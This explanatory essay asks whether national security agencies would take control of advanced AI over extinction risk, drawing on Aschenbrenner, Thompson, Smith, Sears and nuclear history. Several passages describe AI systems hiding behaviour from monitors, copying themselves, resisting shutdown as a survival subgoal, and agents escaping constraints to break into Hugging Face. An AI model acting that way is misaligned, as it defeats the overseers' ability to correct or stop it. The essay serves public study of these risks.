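# Extinction-level AI risk and the national security state: whether governments would step in, and what they have done

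## What would count as a security response to extinction-level AI risk?

Extinction-level AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence leads to the death of all or nearly all people. The national security state consists of the intelligence, defence, law-enforcement and related bodies that protect a country against serious threats. Some writers expect that if advanced AI really threatened human survival, these bodies would foresee the danger and take control of the technology. This is hard to test because a government can treat AI as a security matter for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

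The United States illustrates the difficulty, because an intelligence chief now coordinates its AI policy but the danger he stresses is falling behind China. On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force on AI. Clayton described the job as staying ahead of China, saying, "The risk of not being first is high" (The Korea Times, *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*, 2026). In a September interview he had called AI a "national security issue" and argued against pausing its development (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

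### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing text to operating a computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers run large numbers of examples through a network of simple processing units and adjust the strength of the connections, known as weights, until the output improves, rather than writing out rules by hand. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can run the model, but the people who trained it often cannot trace why an input leads to a particular output. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a government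 that wanted to control frontier AI would have to deal with only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China.

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a machine could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) traces the idea from Good to recent forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, so an American official who uses the phrase may now mean an ordinary chatbot.

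### Two routes to extinction

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for severe cases, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and lists three conditions that must all be met for this to happen. The system must be able to undermine control, for instance by hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans or copying itself to other computers. It must tend to use that ability against people's wishes. And someone must deploy it where it has the access to do harm.

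Such a tendency can arise without malice, because training can reward a poor stand-in for what the developers want, or the model can learn the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The argument that AI could cause extinction extends this concern to far more capable systems. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, holds that such a system would form subgoals in pursuit of whatever goal its developers set. He thinks the most dangerous subgoal is survival, because people who try to switch the system off then become obstacles.

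Some experts regard extinction from AI as plausible. Others argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The 2026 assessment concluded that the systems of the day could not yet cause loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks, but it drew on evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints and broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, so the conclusion about current systems needs to be reassessed. The break-in does not settle the disagreement over extinction, which is about future systems.

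Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to do harm. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models in their operations, but most of what they do is far from threatening human extinction. Biological weapons are more serious, since a pathogen can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It is uncertain how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hinder people. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, since a person could instruct an AI system to escape human control.

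### The statement of 2023 and the argument of 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of computing's Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Leaders of Meta did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They did not estimate the risk or specify who should reduce it or how, but they compared it to two risks that governments already treat as matters for security planning.

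The subject reached a far larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a post that drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

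These percentages are personal judgements rather than measurements, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figures also refer to different outcomes. Hinton's 10% to 20% is for human extinction, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". Many readers took Hubinger's post for a blunder, or for fear marketing shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the resignation less shocking than the replies from people still at the company.

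A year earlier, the Brookings commentary had made a fuller sceptical case, arguing that machines of general intelligence were remote, that progress had slowed, and that policymakers should spend scarce time on more urgent harms. The slowdown did not last. By September 2026, Axios was describing large leaps within a year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research. The argument about priorities depends less directly on the pace of progress, but it weakens as machines of general intelligence become less remote.

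According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. His argument leaves open which part of a government should be involved.

### The bodies that would respond

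Intelligence agencies collect and analyse information about threats, mostly from abroad, and warn political leaders. In the United States, the director of national intelligence heads the intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Defence ministries and armed forces deter and fight enemies, and they buy technology on a large scale. Law-enforcement bodies such as the FBI investigate crimes, and the FBI also hunts foreign spies. Cyber-defence agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warn the owners of computer networks about attacks and help them recover.

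Technical testing is the newest of these functions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Both sit in civilian departments, so the officials who know the models best may not have secret intelligence or coercive powers. Spies, soldiers and detectives normally work against foreign powers, terrorists or thieves, and an AI system that its makers cannot stop does not fit any of those categories well.

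### A ladder of responses

Governments can do very different things in the name of security. Seven of them, in rough order of how far the state overrides a company's own choices, are:

1. Watching. Officials gather information and assess the danger. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.
2. Testing. Officials examine models themselves. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for secret benchmarking of AI and for government access to new models before anyone else, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.
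3. Buying. Agencies adopt AI for their own work. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum on its use across the national security agencies.
4. Restricting exports. A government stops companies from selling key goods abroad, as the United States has done with advanced AI chips for China.
5. Compelling a company. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, a president could order a firm to fill a government contract ahead of its other customers.
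6. Taking over development. The state runs the work itself, as the US Army did when the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Government control can also grow without public ownership, which some writers call soft nationalization.
7. Stopping it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

A higher rung is not always safer. A government that takes over AI development may push it faster, and one that buys a lot of AI gains a stake in the technology's success. Testing protects people only if somebody can act on a bad result. The June order shows that a government can want test results and still resist regulation. In the opening of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

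### Four threats under one name

Whether a measure counts also depends on the threat it targets. When officials call AI a security matter, they may mean that a rival state could build stronger systems first and gain a military or economic edge. Clayton's remark about being first and the limits on chip exports both concern this threat.

They may mean the theft of models. A spy or criminal who copies a model's weights gets the product of a very expensive training run and can try to remove the model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem for models whose developers publish the weights, since nobody can recall them and people can use them where no one is monitoring.

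They may mean misuse, where Trump says federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors. Or they may mean loss of control, where the danger comes from a system that the country's own companies built, possibly with the government's encouragement.

A government can act strongly on rivalry, theft and misuse while doing very little about loss of control. It could guard the laboratories, block chip sales and prosecute hackers while every company kept training models that nobody knows how to align. Some security measures also help against loss of control. A laboratory that can stop a spy from copying weights out of its computers is better placed to stop a model from copying itself. But the aims can also conflict, because a country that fears losing a race has a reason to avoid safety measures that slow it down. Clayton takes the opposite view, that being first will "better enable us to address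 those risks". The disagreement is about whether a leading country would give up some of its lead to be more careful or use all of it to stay ahead.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how a problem moves from ordinary politics to the security state, a process they called securitization. In their account, danger alone does not make a threat a security issue. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, yet only terrorism has led governments to mass surveillance and war.

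The theory has four parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. That something is the referent object, most often the state. An audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, has to accept the claim. Exceptional measures then follow, outside the normal rules of politics. Until the audience accepts the claim, the declaration is only a "securitizing move". The scholars who developed the theory saw the process as risky, since emergency powers escape legal limits and one state's precautions can alarm another. Some of their critics reply that certain dangers, such as climate change, are grave enough to justify securitization.

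The 2023 statement fits the pattern of a securitizing move. Scientists and executives declared a threat to humanity as a whole, which makes it what scholars call macrosecuritization. Their audience included governments, but they did not specify what measures to take. In 2026, Clayton spoke as an official with real authority, but about a threat to American primacy from an adversary. If his audience accepts that claim, exceptional measures could follow without anyone in power having accepted the scientists' claim.

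On this reading, a security response to extinction-level risk is one in which officials treat humanity's survival as at stake and use powers beyond ordinary policy against loss of control over AI or its gravest misuse. This test is demanding and can miss some security work because, as later scholars have pointed out, security also operates through everyday surveillance and paperwork that nobody declares to be an emergency. Monitoring and testing are routine work of this kind, and they could matter a good deal.

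The words governments use are a poor guide to which threat they have in mind. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which words appear close together in European, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with health in the European texts, robustness in the American ones and stability in the Chinese ones. These associations cannot show what officials did, and the American texts include an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper also treats AI as already securitized in all three places, but by the 1998 standard much of what it describes, such as the European Union's certification of high-risk products, is ordinary regulation.

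## Why do some expect security agencies to take charge of advanced AI?

This expectation rests on two arguments. The first, from 2024, is that superintelligence will matter so much in war that the American government cannot leave it to start-ups. Several commentators made the second in March 2026, arguing that no state can let a private company hold power that rivals its own army. Both are predictions about what governments will do, so someone who dreads the outcome can still find them convincing.

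### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first argument in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), his long essay on where AI is heading. "The Project" is his name for a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and then superintelligence. The argument has five steps:

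1. Superintelligence will decide military power. It would produce new weapons and hacking tools so fast that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. A lead of a few months over a rival could settle a war.
2. Officials will come to see this. Each generation of models will do visibly more than the last, and at some point there will be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or one that hacks critical systems by itself.
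3. Private companies cannot keep out the spies of a determined state. To keep the weights safe, a laboratory would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring of its staff, secure rooms of the kind that intelligence agencies use, and physical protection for its data centres. Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could manage this without the government.
4. Private companies cannot provide a sound chain of command. Whoever directs a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and neither a chief executive nor the board of a non-profit should hold that power. Laws, courts and the readiness of generals to refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed at their first test.
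5. The government will therefore take the lead. Aschenbrenner calls it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compares it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

Researchers could remain private employees even if the government took the lead. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the companies that own the data centres. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He points out that private firms would have a much larger role than they do in nuclear weapons, where they make components but may never possess an assembled bomb. Once the dangerous period had passed, the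 companies could develop civilian uses, much as Boeing used its work on military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

He expected shocking advances in 2025 or 2026, a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and a project under way between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just begun. He thought AI systems would be rapidly improving their own successors by 2028 or 2029, and that superintelligence would exist by 2030.

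In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the first months of Covid-19 to argue that such a sudden change is plausible. In late February 2020 he could see that infections were growing exponentially, yet the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. He concludes that governments are bad at foreseeing where exponential growth leads, but act with enormous force once a threat is close enough. He expects the response to AI to be just as late and clumsy, and adds that the Manhattan Project also began slowly.

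Covid shows that a government can change course in a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that security agencies will be in charge, since governors, health officials and Congress led most of the American response. The pandemic also produced daily counts of the sick and the dead, which made the threat hard to deny, and AI may not give such a clear signal. The analogy also makes the forecast hard to test before the last of its dates has passed, because officials could seem indifferent until then even if a dramatic response is coming.

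Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive: he considers the project inevitable and leaves open whether it will be good. He says he believes in the private sector and would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry, and he is not confident that a government project would be competent. Yet the third and fourth steps are reasons why the government *should* take over. They support a prediction only if officials find them persuasive and are able to act on them. Situational Awareness offers little support for this beyond Aschenbrenner's confidence that people in Washington will see superintelligence his way once its importance for national security is clear. A government could agree that the laboratories have terrible security but order them to improve it, leaving the companies in charge.

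Aschenbrenner also discusses loss of control in the chapter. He thinks competition could push every company to neglect safety, and that regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changes every week. He imagines a leader deciding whether to delay a training run by three months. The safety measurements look ambiguous, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He would rather have a government make that choice than a start-up.

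But he expects the government to step in for reasons other than fear of losing control. He thinks the trigger is fairly likely to be the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the laboratories. He also expects officials to conclude from a frightening demonstration that AI will be a decisive military technology, which gives them a reason to build it before anyone else does.

### The state's monopoly on force

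The second argument came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk because it would not drop two limits from its contract, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill with no human involved. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, saw this as the start of a larger conflict. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the US government would have every incentive to destroy the company (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

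Thompson argued that law between countries ultimately depends on power. In his view, the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea because some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, limit what even a superpower can do. If AI becomes such a capability, the company that controls it will have a power base that could rival the American military. Thompson therefore saw only two possible outcomes. Either Anthropic would leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. He accepted that the models of the time were nowhere near rivalling the military. His argument was about where the technology was going, and he took his view of that from Amodei.

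Many readers took Thompson's argument as an endorsement of what the Pentagon was doing. Thompson told TBPN, a technology talk show, that he had not been calling it good or bad. When he wrote that an independent power base would be intolerable, he meant intolerable to the people who hold power. He gave the example of taxes, which people pay because the law requires it and people with guns ultimately enforce the law. He thought companies that expect to build the most powerful technology in history should expect people with guns to want a say in it. He included foreign powers, since China might attack Taiwan's chip factories if it saw the United States pulling too far ahead.

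Thompson also explained to TBPN why AI began in private hands when the atomic bomb did not. The industry's capital spending is approaching a trillion dollars a year, while government contracts for AI are worth single-digit billions, so developers have to sell to everybody. Decades earlier, Robert Noyce, a founder of the chip maker Intel, made a similar choice to sell chips to the government but not design them for it, because he expected the civilian market to be far larger. These sums cast some doubt on Aschenbrenner's project, which depends on Congress finding trillions of dollars. It would be much cheaper for a government that wanted command over AI to let the companies keep selling to ordinary customers while dictating the terms on which they operate.

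The economics writer Noah Smith, who counts Amodei as a friend, took Thompson's side in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. His argument starts from an old idea in political theory, that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force. If a private militia could defeat the army, the state could no longer make laws or keep anybody safe. This is why an American may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. The people who build frontier AI expect it to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, so in Smith's view they cannot also expect to keep full control of it. He writes that if one company won the race, its chief executive would become "the Emperor of Earth", which no government would allow. The venture capital firm a16z published a similar thought experiment about "McBombalds", a company that keeps its own nuclear arsenal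 while its executives promise that everyone can trust them.

Smith's emperor scenario holds only if the superintelligence "does not become fully autonomous", which means engineers have solved the problem of control well enough for the system to obey its owner's orders. The argument is based mainly on AI's power, not its danger. It gives reason to expect that governments will want to decide who gives the orders, but not that they will make developers slow down or take more care. In the dispute that prompted the argument, the company wanted limits and the Pentagon wanted them removed. An official who took the comparison with nuclear weapons seriously might also conclude that nobody should build such a system until someone knows how to control it, but neither Thompson nor Smith draws that conclusion.

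A reader of Noahpinion objected that Amodei could not become a dictator without physical weapons, because the military could cut the power lines to his data centres. That may be true of a company today, but it becomes less certain if AI systems can attack the military's networks or if copies of a model are running in many places. Still, the objection suggests that to preserve its monopoly on force, a government may only need to be able to stop a company, which is much less than owning it or running its research.

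Smith makes a separate argument from danger. A chatbot could only advise a would-be killer, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could do much of the work. He imagines an angry teenager who gets round an agent's safeguards and has it design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. Societies accept some dangerous machines for their benefits, and he gives the example of cars, which people can buy even though a driver can kill a crowd. But he writes in Noahpinion that he suspects the real reason governments do not regulate agents as weapons is that nobody has yet used one that way, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before 11 September 2001. He predicts controls on misuse, but only after an attack.

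### Karp on nationalization

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, a software company and American military contractor, has predicted that the state will take ownership of AI companies. At a conference in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said in crude terms that Silicon Valley was foolish to think it could take away everyone's white-collar jobs, turn its back on the military and still avoid nationalization. This overlaps with Thompson's view that a defiant company invites retaliation, but it adds public anger about jobs, which is unrelated to the balance of military power. In June he predicted that full nationalization would be the mainstream position of the American left within two years, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*.

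By September, Karp's argument was about legal liability. NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* reports him arguing that a company whose products carry "unlimited risks" also carries unlimited liability, and that the only way to deal with this is to ask the government to take over the business. When the interviewer pressed him on whether the government should do so, he was unsure. In this account, danger leads to state ownership, but the companies ask for it themselves to escape their creditors and the courts, and intelligence and defence officials play no part. A government that rescued a company in this way would inherit its dangerous models without necessarily having a plan for them.

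### Why governments stay customers for most technologies

In a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics, accepted that AI would advance enormously and be essential to military competition, but denied that this implies a Manhattan Project. Electricity also spread quickly and gave a huge advantage to the countries that had it, and every tank and missile depends on it, yet private companies developed it and still generate most of it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet were vital to armed forces too. Governments became customers for these technologies, and often not the largest ones.

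Tabarrok argues that a state can protect its military secrets without owning the industries its weapons depend on. A stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but knowing how to generate electricity isn't enough to build one, so the government can leave the early stages of production open and guard only the last few. Even the bombers and submarines that Aschenbrenner compares AI to come from largely private supply chains. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because governments directly oversee an unusually large share of their production.

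In Tabarrok's view, which pattern AI follows depends on how much has to be added to a model before it is useful in war. In 2024, models seemed to need a lot added. On a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, but a company that built software around a model so that it could work through a task step by step solved between 14% and 23%. If models are raw inputs like this, the armed forces can buy them like anyone else and combine them with their own secret data and tools. If a model is more like an oracle and an army in one, Tabarrok agrees that governments will fight to keep it from everyone else.

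That concession matters more now than in 2024, because a system that can act by itself is closer to a finished weapon than to a raw input such as electricity, which cannot choose a target or work out how to reach it. By March 2026, Smith was writing in Noahpinion that agents had become reliable and could carry out increasingly complicated tasks over long periods. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had built them as a weapon. When more of the final product is in the weights, a thief gains more by copying them, and a government protects less by guarding only the last stages. Tabarrok's own test therefore supports state control more strongly than when he proposed it. It does not support complete control, because the same models write software and answer letters for millions of customers, and locking them away would deprive a country of most of their value.

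Dwarkesh Patel, an American interviewer and essayist, answered both Aschenbrenner and Thompson in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* in March 2026. He argued that AI resembles industrialization, which changed the whole economy, more than a nuclear bomb, which does one thing. The Industrial Revolution also led to weapons such as chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually the atomic bomb. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses, rather than giving the state power over every factory. Patel would do the same with AI by outlawing destructive acts such as cyberattacks, whether a person or a machine carries them out. He would also outlaw government abuses such as mass surveillance.

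Patel agrees that it is crazy to entrust superintelligence to private companies, but sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better. This counts against wanting a government takeover, but not against Aschenbrenner and Thompson where they only predict one, since governments do many things they are not qualified to do.

His point about competition is more directly relevant to their predictions. Several companies make frontier models, so a government that cannot agree terms with one can buy from another. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI after a dispute with Anthropic. Patel conceded on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would be unacceptable for a single company to be private if it had an insurmountable lead and could build robot armies that might take over the world. He said this was the crux of the disagreement, because he expects many competitive firms at every level of the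 industry. Aschenbrenner expects the cost of data centres to leave only two or three leading developers.

Competition between AI companies still leaves governments some reasons to take over. It makes theft easier, because spies have more laboratories to choose from. Smith also thinks that a handful of executives, each with a superintelligence, would be warlords, and that governments would find them as unacceptable as a single emperor. Patel's answer works best if the state can buy systems as good as the ones the companies keep for themselves.

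### Limits of law and property

Other critics objected that Thompson had left out the law. Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, called Thompson's essay a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber read the same passage as a case against corporate rule, on the grounds that elected leaders, not the heads of contractors, should set defence policy. But he complained that Congress was missing from the affair.

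Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration in 2025, made the fullest legal objection. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he agreed that private firms probably should not set military policy through contracts, but noted that defence contracts routinely limit how the armed forces may use a product and that two administrations had accepted Anthropic's terms. If the Pentagon now disliked those terms, he argued, it could have cancelled the contract and written new purchasing rules to stop other suppliers from passing on similar limits. By threatening to ruin the company, the government told every American business to trade on its terms or not at all, which in Ball's view amounts to the end of private property. He also warned against equating "democratic" control of AI with government control.

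Thompson's choice between submission and destruction left out Ball's alternative, which is that a government can refuse to buy. Thompson told TBPN he hoped that Congress would pass a law on digital surveillance and that Anthropic would then sell to the military under it. It is less clear whether law would restrain a government that felt threatened. Ball thought that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, almost certainly lacked the power to carry out his broadest threat, which was to cut Anthropic off from every company that does business with the military. But Ball also believed the republic was dying, and he did not claim that the law would restrain the government.

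Ball expected the threat to raise the cost of capital for American AI companies and make foreign customers look for other suppliers. A government that seizes an industry to win a race may therefore slow it down.

Ball also wrote in Hyperdimensional that the Trump administration believed in early 2026 that AI's capabilities had begun to level off the previous summer, and regarded AI as a normal technology. If so, it threatened Anthropic for more ordinary reasons than fear of an emerging rival to the American military, among them hostility to a company it considered a political enemy and reluctance to depend on a supplier it did not trust. This weakens the quarrel as evidence for Thompson's prediction. The quarrel shows that the American state is willing to coerce an AI company, but much less about what officials would do if they came to believe in superintelligence.

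### Where extinction risk fits in

Neither argument shows that security agencies would act because AI might kill everyone. In Situational Awareness, officials act because of spies and weapons, and take on safety only after joining the race. Aschenbrenner hopes that a country with a clear lead would use some of that lead to solve safety problems, but none of his five steps gives it a reason to. Thompson and Smith explain why a state would not let a chief executive control a superintelligence, but say much less about a superintelligence that nobody controls.

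Smith's reasoning could also apply to an AI system that ignored everyone's orders. If it could defeat the army, it would break the state's monopoly on force more completely than any company could, so a government that guards its monopoly should fear it. But officials would have to accept this possibility in advance, based on test results and expert argument. Smith expects governments to wait for an attack before they regulate AI agents as weapons, and Aschenbrenner expects them to wait for a frightening demonstration. A smaller disaster might persuade them in time, but they could also take it as proof that the weapon is useful and build more of it.

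## How have states responded to earlier technologies that threatened everyone?

Governments have previously faced technologies that could kill people everywhere. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, tried to explain why they have so often failed to act together against them. Security policy usually protects a state or, in the "human security" approach, individual citizens. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a policy of the same name that would protect humankind's survival from dangers that people create. Its main tools would be mutual restraint and resilience, planned over generations.

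In his doctoral dissertation, Sears moved from what states should do to why they do not do it. He defended it in Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023). Five months later he died in a fire in Montreal, before he could turn it into a book.

### Sears's theory of failure

The dissertation's abstract, which appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, presents a theory of "macrosecuritization failure". It explains why great powers rarely accept that a threat to all of humanity justifies exceptional measures. The process runs roughly as follows:

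1. Scientists, officials or campaigners declare that a technology endangers everyone and call for extraordinary joint action.
2. No world government exists to accept the claim on humanity's behalf, so the decision falls to the great powers. Sears defined a great power as a state able to destroy humanity, which left the United States, Russia and China.
3. Inside each great power, two accounts of the danger compete. Either the technology itself is the threat, or the threat is a rival who might get ahead with it.
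4. If fear of the rival wins, leaders still take extraordinary measures, but they take them for the nation. As *Against Aschenbrenner* summarizes Sears, these measures often rely on military force and deterrence. Joint restraint then looks like a way of losing.

Three conditions influence which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength and goals of the domestic groups that support each account, and political leaders' beliefs about the threat. Sears studied the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72), and AI since 2014.

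Nathan Sears counts a case as a success when the great powers agree that a threat is existential and take extraordinary action. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a Cambridge researcher who knew him, lists biological weapons, nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons among the threats on which they agreed. They did not agree on climate change, AI, a ban on nuclear weapons or the international control of atomic energy.

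This standard measures agreement between governments, not how much danger remains. The theory also risks being circular. If rivalry causes failure, and failure to agree is the main sign of rivalry, no case could count against the theory. The three conditions are useful only where historians can establish them from other evidence, such as what leaders said in private.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a different objection. Somebody has to decide what humanity is and needs, and a powerful state could pass off its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which are uncertain and may be distant. Security agencies mostly deal with threats, while extinction from AI is still a risk in this sense.

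### The atomic bomb, 1939–45

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Szilard had seen the danger years earlier and had tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites Katja Grace's judgement that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success.

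The letter reached Roosevelt in October, after war had broken out in Europe. He set up a committee, which met within days and obtained $6,000 for experiments with uranium and graphite. A stronger research body under the engineer Vannevar Bush took over in June 1940, but funding remained small given how powerful the weapon might be. In the summer of 1941, a British government committee concluded that about 11 kilograms of a rare form of uranium would be enough for a bomb, and that scientists could build it in time to affect the war. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt in October. On 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the programme's leaders met in Washington to begin an all-out effort. The Army took charge of construction in 1942. The Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its height.

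The full effort came 28 months after the letter, which supports Aschenbrenner's remark that the project began slowly. But the US government acted without a disaster to prompt it. It feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and once it had a credible estimate that the bomb would work soon enough to matter, it responded by building the bomb itself.

Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after Allied investigators in Europe had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

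In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion could set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose energy too fast to sustain itself, and the work continued. Because the scientists could examine the danger with known physics, the Army did not have to decide whose intuition to trust. No comparable calculation exists for whether people could control a superintelligence.

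The Manhattan Project's fame can make it harder to use as evidence. *Narrative and nuclear weapons politics* describes its history as a kind of creation story, retold as an unparalleled feat of science and collective effort. People who propose a "Manhattan Project for AI" may be relying on that admiration. The 1946 attempt at international control is a more relevant precedent for protecting humanity from a technology.

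### The failure of international control

In March 1946 an American group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or manage all uranium mines and every plant capable of making material for bombs. Countries could do harmless atomic work under licence. The group doubted that inspectors could police nationally owned plants, because much of their equipment could serve either power stations or weapons. Under its plan, a country's seizure of a plant would clearly warn the others.

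Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a modified version to the United Nations on 14 June. He told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying all existing bombs before setting up any system of control.

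Neither side would go first. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Moscow. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in August 1949.

This is close to what Sears's theory predicts. Baruch spoke about the fate of humanity, but his terms would have left the United States as the only nuclear power until it was satisfied with other countries' conduct. One study Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, which is the kind of suspicion Hobson and Corry have in mind. In another study she reviews, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe attribute the failure more broadly to Cold War tension, sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American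 domestic politics. They also stress how unusual it was for great powers to discuss such a plan at all. Proposals that would normally have seemed naive had become respectable because of the shock of the bomb.

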